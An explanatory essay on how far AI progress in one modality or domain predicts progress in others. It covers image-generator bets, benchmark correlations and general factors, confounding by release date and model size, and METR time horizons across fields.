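# What AI progress in one modality tells us about progress in others, and how selective evidence misleads

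## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved at different speeds at writing text and computer code, solving mathematics problems, generating pictures and video, and steering robots. Few people follow every field closely, so people often judge the unfamiliar ones by a familiar one. Suppose someone sees image generators go from muddled to nearly faultless in three years, and concludes that AI reasoning must be improving as fast, or that household robots must be close behind. The strength of that inference depends on exactly what the person is claiming and on what connects image generation to reasoning or robotics.

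A *modality* is a type of input or output, such as text, images, video, sound or robot movement. A *domain* is a field of tasks, such as mathematics, programming or driving. One modality can contain many domains, as text does with mathematics and law. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. When people say that AI has improved at something, they often mean that scores on a few benchmarks went up, but sometimes they are only judging from an impressive picture.

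### A bet about pictures

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a $100 bet that the blogger Scott Alexander made with a commenter called Vitor in June 2022. DALL-E 2, the best-known image generator at the time, could draw the objects in a request but mixed up which belonged with which. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The bet named five requests of this kind, with ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail for three of the five requests.

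The best systems scored none out of five in June 2022, one in September 2022, two in January 2024, three in December 2024 and five in June 2025. The graders changed along the way, with a data-labelling company judging the second and third rounds and Alexander himself judging the fourth. Both Vitor and Alexander went well beyond the bet and used pictures to argue about AI in general. In 2022, Vitor took the muddled pictures as a sign that such systems lacked an internal model of the world, and pointed to the same failure in language models. After the final result, Alexander concluded that progress in AI art supports his view that "real understanding" is only pattern-matching at greater depth.

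The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but rejected the conclusion, even for pictures. He asked the winning model for a row of five odd characters, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times running. Image generators have improved since. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a pelican rides a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican and a horse rides the astronaut. The picture is impressive, but better pictures don't settle what we can conclude about a different field.

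### Level, rate and reach

Here, A is the field someone has watched and B is the field they want to know about. "AI is good at A, so it must be good at B" can mean at least three different claims.

A claim about *level* is that a system good at A is also good at B now. Such claims are often wrong. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, compares the gold medal that Google's Gemini Deep Think won at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a test of reading analog clocks, on which the top model was right 50.1% of the time. The United Nations University (UNU) puts the human score on that test at 90.1%. The medal and the clock score may come from different models, so the comparison describes the state of the art rather than a single system.

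Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*. Compared with a person, a jagged system is strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define jaggedness relative to people, so a system equally far below people at everything would count as smooth. To measure it, they subtract the average human score on a task from the model's score, then divide by the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely people differ. They also cap extreme values so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate the result. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest whose human entrants they treat as experts, and 1.02 below the human average on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

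A claim about *rate* is that fast improvement in A means fast improvement in B. In the same worked example, the stronger skill improved less. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor model, scored 2.29 on the mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, which were rises of 0.30 and 1.49 standard deviations. Someone who had looked only at levels would have thought mathematics was improving faster, and someone who had followed only the mathematics would have badly underestimated the gain on the puzzles. Two benchmarks are very few, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. The mathematics score also had little room to rise, because the contest has 15 questions and the older model already averaged 13.2.

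A *reach* claim is a claim that success in A shows B will be solved eventually. Alexander's conclusion about understanding is one example. Reach claims are hard to test because, without a date, no failure so far can count against them. Marcus, arguing the other side, did give a date. He predicted that failures like the five-legged dog would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Reach also reveals little about what happens on the way. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that AI may stay jagged for a long time and still end up better than people at most or all things. She would rather ask in what order abilities arrive, and how far apart. She expects long gaps, for fairly mundane reasons. Computers can check proofs and programs automatically, and developers can use those checks to train models, but nobody can quickly score a business strategy. Someone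 can paste a code base into a model, but a university's finance procedures are spread across outdated documents and what colleagues remember. In some jobs, opponents try to make the system fail, and some jobs require physical work. If she is right, someone could be correct about the reach of AI and still be wrong by many years about how fast it will progress in the domain that concerns them.

### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

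People readily make the level inference because it works on people. A person who can paint an elaborate scene from a one-sentence request has understood the sentence, and can almost certainly read a clock. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that machines don't fit this pattern. Computers could play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult's level, yet could hardly match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. His observation that what is hard for people may be easy for machines, and the reverse, is called *Moravec's paradox*. He explained that brains have evolved over hundreds of millions of years to be good at seeing and moving, so these feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

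Robotics still supplies the standard examples. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, points out that language models can solve olympiad problems but can't write down the answer with a pencil. According to the technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks.

Moravec's paradox is less well supported as a law for predicting which problems AI will solve next. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, points out in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. A test would require a sample of all tasks, each scored for its difficulty for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy only for people or only for machines. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe,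 or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. This selection alone produces a negative relation between the two scores. He adds that computer vision was a stock example of the paradox, but people stopped citing it after deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. Other writers find the idea more useful. Gradient Updates, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, has used Moravec's explanation to project which jobs AI will automate first, though it calls the projection speculative.

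Narayanan's objection seems right about prediction. But the individual cases still hold, and they are enough to undermine the inference "B is easier than A for me, so a machine that does A will soon do B". That inference needs some link between the two fields other than how hard each is for humans.

### Four ways that A and B could be connected

*Transfer* is improvement in one domain or modality caused by training in another, as when training on mathematics problems makes a model better at legal argument.

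A *common cause* raises performance in several domains at once without any transfer between them. More computing power and more investment are two examples. A company with more money can hire one team for pictures and another for code, and both products improve even though neither team helps the other.

Two explanations for why AI abilities improve together are hard to tell apart from the outside. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes them as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it for one purpose improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Scores on many benchmarks do rise together, a pattern statisticians summarise as a general factor,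 but this would happen in either world. The worlds differ in what happens to a skill that nobody is paying to improve, which would get better anyway in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

Progress in one area may also have *no connection* to progress in another. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, was superhuman at that game and could do nothing else. Its victories were very little help in predicting when computers would write a decent essay.

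The remaining possibility is a *shared component*, and it matters most for the person watching pictures. An image generator contains a language component, the text encoder, which turns the written request into numbers that an image network uses to guide the drawing. Many newer systems first use a full language model to expand a short request into a detailed description. Ethan Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, describes one such system, Google's Nano Banana Pro, which pairs a good image model with a smart AI that directs it and looks things up. Better pictures can therefore come from better handling of language. Alexander guessed this in 2022, writing that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" DALL-E 2's problems.

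Early evidence supported his view. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Google's Imagen, reported that enlarging the text encoder improved pictures significantly more than enlarging the image network did. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) described a similar gain from a larger encoder, with the training data and the design of the image network held fixed, although the models in that comparison had not finished training.

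In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) kept one image network fixed and changed only the language model that wrote its instructions. The language models were six sizes from one family, ranging from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Each turned a user's request into a structured list of objects, positions and relations, which the image network used to draw the picture. The score on GenEval++, which tests whether a picture matches its request, rose from 46.4% to 86.8%. The language models had no special training for this task, but the image network had been trained on structured lists like these, so the result applies to generators trained to use them.

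A finding from the same summer suggests the opposite. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) averaged each word's encoding over unrelated sentences where it appeared in the same position. This stripped the encoder's output of everything except each word's meaning and its place in the sentence. On most tests of three recent generators, an automated judge rated the resulting pictures no worse than the normal ones at least 65% of the time. For two older generators with a different design, the figures were 0.2% and 4%. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that recent image networks work out most of the grammar themselves.

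The two results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues changed which words reached the image network, while Spingarn and colleagues changed how the encoder represented the same words. A language model can help by specifying what goes where in the picture, even if the image network needs no help with grammar. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that larger language models improved some composition skills much more than others. A viewer can't see which part of the system improved. If a new generator is better because its image network is better, we can't learn anything about language models from its pictures.

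A shared component is not always enough for progress in one modality to carry over to another. Physical Intelligence adapted its own robot model to a set of household chores, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, and reached an average success rate of 52%. It also adapted a standard vision-language model, which had learned from pictures and text but lacked the broad prior training on robot data. That model completed none of the chores and got 9% of the way through them on average. The company was testing its own product, but the gap is very large.

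A thought experiment separates the four connections. Suppose all work on A stopped tomorrow.

| Connection | What happens to B |
|---|---|
| Transfer | B slows down, because it loses whatever training on A was adding. |
| Common cause | B continues while the money and computing power last, and may speed up if it inherits A's share. |
| Shared component | B continues if only A's own parts were affected, and slows if work on the component stopped too. |
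| No connection | B continues as before. |

Two fields that share a common cause look almost the same here as two unconnected fields, but the difference matters to a forecaster. If the same investment drives both fields, fast progress in A is evidence that the money is flowing, and therefore evidence about progress in B, even though A does nothing for B. If the fields are unconnected, progress in A is not evidence about B. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to cut the investment and see whether both fields slow.

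### How far one observation should move a belief

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation is useless as evidence for the claim, however striking it is.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that text reasoning will improve sharply this year. Then a new image generator appears with a leap in quality. Suppose such a leap has probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, making it twice as likely if the claim is true. To update, the person multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure, which gives 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the claim and 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.28 against it. The claim's new probability is its share of the total, 0.24 / 0.52, or about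 46%. This is a large increase, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

Suppose instead that image quality had a 0.8 probability of leaping whether or not the claim was true, perhaps because the leap came from a better image network. The ratio would be 1, and the claim's probability would stay at 30%. The ratio can also fall below 1. If the company achieved the leap by moving researchers from text to pictures, the probability of the leap might be 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, which would lower the claim's probability to about 18%.

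The pictures are equally good in all three cases, but the ratio of the two probabilities differs. People who are impressed by a picture seldom ask how likely the leap would have been if the claim were false. Both probabilities depend on which of the four connections holds and on how the picture reached the viewer, since people share successes more readily than failures (a selection effect). Each claim also needs its own pair of probabilities. The same leap could reasonably double the odds of a claim about text reasoning this year and leave the odds of a claim about household robots roughly unchanged.

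## Correlations between benchmark scores

One way to find out whether systems that are good at one task are also good at another is to test many systems on both and compare the rankings. Enough language model scores are public to do this. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, choosing them so that every pair had at least five models in common. For each pair it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

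A language model's strong performance in mathematics is therefore evidence that it also does well at coding. The two medians are also surprisingly close. If mathematical ability had little to do with coding ability, scores on mathematics tests should correlate far more strongly with each other than with scores on coding tests. Because of results like this, many researchers summarise a model with a single number.

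### How analysts extract a general factor

Analysts start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Because benchmarks use different scales, analysts rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Then they measure how much of the variation in the table a single dimension accounts for. If the share is large, they call that dimension a *general factor*. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the idea in 1904, after observing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

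The first component in *principal component analysis* is the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most across models. If every pair of p benchmarks has correlation r, this component weights them equally and accounts for (1 + (p − 1)r) / p of the total variance. That share is 10% for ten uncorrelated benchmarks and 73% for ten that correlate at 0.7. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

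*Factor analysis* begins with an equation for where scores come from. With one factor, a model's score on benchmark j is

z_j = λ_j f + ε_j

Here f is the model's position on the factor, λ_j (the loading) is how strongly benchmark j depends on the factor, and ε_j is the part specific to that benchmark, including noise. Each additional factor adds a term. Principal components mix shared and benchmark-specific variation, while factor analysis uses factors to explain only the variation that benchmarks share. A factor's share of this common variance is therefore different from a component's share of the total variance.

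Even a table of random numbers has a largest component. In *parallel analysis*, analysts generate many random tables of the same shape as the real one and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in 95% of them.

### One large dimension and a smaller one

In the essay that distinguished the deep and contingent worlds, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half the variance. The second was only borderline in the parallel analysis. It separated two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from *agentic* tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as operating a computer. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all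 OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness".

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because many models had no score on many benchmarks. Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which probably makes the table look more orderly than a complete one would.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* assumes a single dimension from the outset. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the score as

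score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts all the values of C, D and α until the predictions come as close as possible to the known scores. Because easy and hard benchmarks end up on one scale, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if nobody gave them the same test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the full table.

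They admit that a single number can't really capture a model's abilities, and say they assumed one for simplicity. The predictions were still fairly accurate, with an average R² (the share of variation they account for) of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors followed a pattern, though. Some Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several scored lower on GeoBench, a multimodal test on which Gemini models scored higher than predicted. This pattern resembles the second component, but both analyses use Epoch AI's data, so they aren't independent evidence.

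### How a shared calendar creates correlation

Suppose two skills are unrelated and different teams work on them. Scores on each skill rise by 10 points a year for three years. Developers release models at an even pace over that time, and each model scores above or below the trend by an independent amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

Scores that rise evenly through a 30-point range have a variance of 30² / 12, or 75. The scatter adds 5², or 25. The two skills share only the variance that comes from release date, so their correlation is 75 / (75 + 25) = 0.75. Subtracting the score expected for each model's release date leaves only the independent scatter, and the correlation drops to zero.

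With twelve such skills, the first component explains (1 + 11 × 0.75) / 12, or 77%, of the variance. An analyst who saw only that number would report a strong general factor, even though none of the skills affects another and no underlying ability exists.

The correlation depends heavily on the length of the period. With the same yearly rise and the same scatter, it would be 0.25 over one year and 0.92 over six. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks, METR's time horizons, covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more from test to test.

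### Adjusting for date and size

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for date using a leaderboard captured on 6 July 2026 from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers under the same conditions. The study included 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

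Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for as much variance as 9.53 benchmarks, above the threshold of 1.79 from random tables. The second accounted for as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis supported keeping only one component. Zhu still extracted three factors to measure how far the first one dominates, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. The first of the three accounted for 74.5%.

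Release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6%. In the plan, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, so the prediction narrowly failed. That near miss matters less than the width of the 95% interval, which ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With only one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the fall was 24.1 points. These data are too imprecise to show how much of the factor's dominance comes from the date trend.

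Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a similar fall in older data. Among 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the total variance before the date trend was removed and 77% after. The correlations between benchmarks that remained averaged 0.71. In random tables of that size, the first component rarely exceeds about 41%, so a steady shared trend can't fully explain why the scores are correlated.

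The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to companies specialising, and argues that release dates can't explain it because the models in each period came out close together. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second only six, and a shorter period lowers correlations even if companies don't specialise. Each figure is also based on seven models, and no second component passed parallel analysis in any of his samples.

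Model size is another common cause. Developers often release a large and a small model in the same month, and the large one tends to do better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 short reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for parameter count. His first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and tracked size about as closely as Zhu's tracked date (R² = 0.474).

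Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, but his results only partly support this. When he included size and allowed for floors and ceilings in the scores, the largest factor accounted for 41% of the common variance. It also accounted for 41% when he allowed for floors and ceilings but left size out, so the drop in its share seems to come from that adjustment. Zhu acknowledges choosing the 15-point threshold after misreading the drop as the effect of a correction for size.

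Kearns's parallel analysis kept five factors, while Zhu's and Krakauer's each kept one. Much of that difference may come from sample size. With thousands of models, random tables produce components barely larger than a single benchmark's variance, so even a modest real dimension stands out. With 96 models, or 19, the same dimension could easily fall below the threshold. Finding one factor in samples this small is therefore weak evidence that only one exists.

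Some correlation remains after each of these adjustments, but date and size are only the easiest causes to look up. Zhu and Krakauer both removed a straight-line trend, which does not remove any curved trend that the benchmarks share. None of these studies adjusted for differences in money, staff or training data between companies that release models at the same time.

### Whether work-like benchmarks measure something separate

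Zhu was mainly interested in four benchmarks that imitate paid work. One, GDPval, compares models' outputs on professional tasks, and another requires a model to follow a bank's policies through a long conversation. Whether such tests measure anything that academic tests miss is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures.

Zhu checked this in two ways and got opposite answers. In the structural test, the work-like benchmarks did not form their own factor after date adjustment, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four work-like benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but so did a broad knowledge test and a hard coding test that Zhu had classed differently.

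In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, for models not used to fit the prediction. The plain average of the other scores accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the work-like benchmarks, and the three factors for 80.8%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excluded zero.

The two answers conflict less than they appear to, because a second dimension can be too weak to pass parallel analysis on 96 models and still slightly improve a prediction. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the result suggests that the whole table has more than one dimension but doesn't show that work-like tasks are special. Even this depends on the prediction method. The three factors improved predictions with two linear methods but worsened them with two methods based on decision trees, which fitted the work-like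 scores less well.

### Text dominates the tables

These tables lack the data needed to compare modalities. Zhu's 12 benchmarks leave out MMMU-Pro, the only one on the leaderboard that combined pictures with text, because too few models had a score on it. Including it would have cut the sample from 96 models to at most 66. The benchmarks behind Krakauer's and Kearns's main results are also text. The rows are all language models, some of which accept images. Image generators and household robots have no rows because they can't take a written physics exam. The correlation of 0.68 between categories therefore can't be used to judge AI reasoning from the quality of AI pictures.

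Even within a single model, the general factor poorly predicts performance on images. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found the familiar general factor, which explained 75% of the total variance across 156 models and 10 standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models three psychological tests in both text and picture form, and the models did worse with pictures on all three. In a game about tracking which boxes are empty, GPT-5 scored 0.631 from pictures alone and 0.989 when text accompanied them, although the text added no new information about the game.

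Another test was Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation with the models' average on standard benchmarks (r = 0.09), though with at most ten models, the true correlation could still be moderate. The text and picture versions used different puzzles, but harder puzzles alone don't explain the models' trouble with pictures. People found the picture version much easier, getting about 81% right against 43–44% for text.

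### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds offer rival explanations for the correlations. The best case for the deep world starts with the history of language models. Models trained to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text overtook specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks, without anyone funding each skill separately. The benchmark scores also fit this account. They correlate nearly as strongly across categories as within them, and much of the correlation remains after adjusting for model date or size.

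The best case for the contingent world starts with developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have little reason to buy this data if improvement in one area spread freely to the rest. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and the Claude models in Epoch AI's analysis excelled at it without being exceptional at advanced mathematics. The correlations could simply reflect how much each company spends. Companies also know which benchmarks people will use to judge them, and can train with those in mind.

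Neither case is decisive. Specialised data might improve many other skills once a developer has paid for it. Epoch AI itself regards Claudiness as fairly weak evidence for the contingent world.

We can't tell the two worlds apart from tables of scores, because the f in z = λf + ε could be a deep ability or the developer's budget. If a larger budget raises each skill separately, in the same proportions as a deep ability would, the scores are the same, and so is every correlation and factor that an analyst calculates from them. A large general factor therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence for either world.

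Psychologists have had a version of this argument for over a century. As Krakauer recounts, Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that a general factor in people's test scores could arise because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If two tests each depend equally on 100 independent abilities and share 70 of them, their scores will correlate at 0.70 even though no general ability exists. A later theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities help one another grow, which produces the same pattern.

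Epoch AI proposes looking for an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. In the deep world, where a shared underlying ability drives the correlations, they should. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks developers haven't trained for. New benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which biases the choice of benchmark. Training experiments, in which researchers improve one skill and measure the others, are a more direct test.

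### Correlated levels and unpredictable gains

All these correlations are between levels of performance. They may not support claims about rates of improvement, such as "coding improved quickly, so mathematics will too", though people often cite them for this. Even on a single task, earlier gains may be a poor guide to later ones. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a May 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, examined published results for Google's PaLM model at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Across tasks, the gain from the first increase in size had almost no relation to the gain from the second (R² = 0.04). Results for two other large models, Gopher and Chinchilla, were similar.

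Commenters objected that some tasks had only about 100 questions, which made their scores noisy. They also said the dozens of tasks gave less evidence than they seemed to, because the scores all came from the same few models, and a quirk of one model could affect many of them. The author replied that noise alone should make the correlation negative, because a lucky score for the middle-sized model raises the first gain and lowers the second by the same amount. Scores that were pure noise would give a correlation of −0.5. Another commenter inferred that past gains must carry some information about future ones, since the correlation was near zero even though noise pushes it down.

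The shape of progress on a benchmark can also make gains misleading, even if every score depends on one general ability, as the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows. In an invented example, benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 1, but X has a difficulty of 0 and Y has a difficulty of 4.

| Capability | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

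Capability rises by the same amount in both steps, but X gains 38 points and then 10, while Y gains 10 and then 38. Someone who saw only X's first gain would overestimate Y's progress in that step, and would also overestimate X's next gain if they extrapolated.

This can't fully explain the 2022 result. The author repeated part of the analysis with logits, a transformation that straightens curves of this shape, and still found no correlation. Commenters suggested that many tasks improve suddenly at an unpredictable model size and then level off. If so, three widely spaced model sizes would usually miss the part of the curve where one gain predicts the next. A forecaster would need scores from many more models, closer together in size, to tell a task that is about to improve sharply from one that has already finished improving.

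## Trends over time in different domains

To compare how fast two fields are improving, we need a unit that means the same thing in both. Benchmark points are a poor unit because the same rise in capability can add many points to one score and few to another, as happened with benchmarks X and Y. The number of points gained also depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers included.

Suppose a model can complete any task that takes a skilled person up to 30 minutes, and its successor can complete any that takes up to an hour. On a programming benchmark where 60 of the 100 tasks take between 30 minutes and an hour, the successor scores 60 points higher. On a legal benchmark where only 10 of the 100 tasks fall in that range, it scores 10 points higher. The successor improved by the same amount in both fields, but someone comparing points would conclude that it improved six times as much at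 programming.

The *harness*, the software that passes a model its instructions and carries out its actions, can also change a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The lower score came from the higher reasoning setting, so extra effort by the model doesn't explain the difference. Anyone who compares an older model's score from the first harness with Astra's from the second will mistake the effect of a better harness for progress in the model.

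### Human time as a unit

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures their ability in human working time instead of points. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

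METR predicts an agent's chance of completing a task with the formula

success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope β measures how strongly a task's length affects success. On METR's own tasks the average slope is about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that slope, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

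Time horizons let us measure progress in doublings. In any field, a rise from one minute to two counts as the same step as a rise from one hour to two. This is a convention, and nobody has shown that the two steps are equally hard. But unlike a gain in benchmark points, a doubling doesn't depend on how many tasks of each length the benchmark's makers chose to write.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, so they overstate how long an experienced employee would need.

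Horizon estimates are imprecise, too. In January 2026, a co-author of METR's original paper stressed that METR could only place Claude Opus 4.5's horizon between 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes, with a best estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons also shrink quickly when a task demands reliability. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the best models' horizon fell from about an hour to about 15 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%.

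### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and found that this condition sometimes fails.

Video length is a very poor basis for a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would reach 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Calling this a 1,000-minute horizon would put video understanding far ahead of programming, but the figure is high only because video length hardly affects the score.

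Long videos may be no harder than short ones because most of their footage is irrelevant. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a benchmark of 3,000 questions whose makers marked the segments needed for each answer. Doubling the length of the relevant footage changed the success rate by −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to +0.3). METR suspects that a question about an hour of video takes roughly as many steps to answer as a question about a minute. People can also skip through footage, so a video's length is a poor measure of how long they take to answer. Actual human times might predict difficulty better, but METR found no ready source of them.

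On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to a job's pay, even though pay should track how long the job takes a human. A METR author still could not explain this in January 2026. METR's 2025 comparison excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

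Even where task length predicts difficulty, a time horizon measured in one field can be a very poor guide to another. Epoch AI describes a calculation by its researcher Tamay Besiroglu in which computers in the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days in chess, though they could not have done a day's programming. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human time, but the contrast between the two fields doesn't depend on the exact figure.

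### The 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's main results in July 2025 were as follows.

| Field | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and software | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently, by how long it drives between failures | About 20 months |
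| Video understanding | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The horizons for computer use were far below those for software, but they grew at a similar pace. When two fields share a doubling time, the weaker one stays behind by a fixed period:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the horizons)

A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings, and a factor of 100 is 6.6. With a doubling time of four months, computer use would trail software by 21 to 27 months, which matches METR's estimate of about two years.

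Whether a gap between two domains is closing depends on how we measure it. Suppose the software horizon grows from 100 minutes to 800 while the computer-use horizon grows from 2 minutes to 16. Both have doubled three times, so the ratio is still 50 and the lag in months is unchanged, but the difference has grown from 98 minutes to 784.

In 2025, estimating AI's level in computer use from its level in programming would have given an answer wrong by a factor of 40 or more, although estimating its rate of progress the same way would have been roughly right. For driving, the estimate of the rate would have been wrong too. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

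Driving is a physical task, which might explain its slower progress. But it was the only field that METR did not measure with a benchmark. METR expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks, which take little effort to run and score and are therefore easy to train on. It doesn't know whether this difference affects only the level of performance or also the rate of improvement. If it affects the rate, software might also have improved more slowly in real workplaces than on benchmarks, and driving would be less of an exception. The similar rates in other fields could also be partly due to which benchmarks people choose to build.

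The broad pattern across fields deserves more trust than any single doubling time, because the individual figures are rough. For one mathematics contest, METR estimated how long people should spend on each question instead of timing anyone. For benchmarks with only an overall score for each model, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. This shortcut exaggerated growth when METR tested it on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with enough detail for a proper calculation. The true slope there is much steeper, so a given rise in score corresponds to a smaller rise in the horizon than the shortcut implies.

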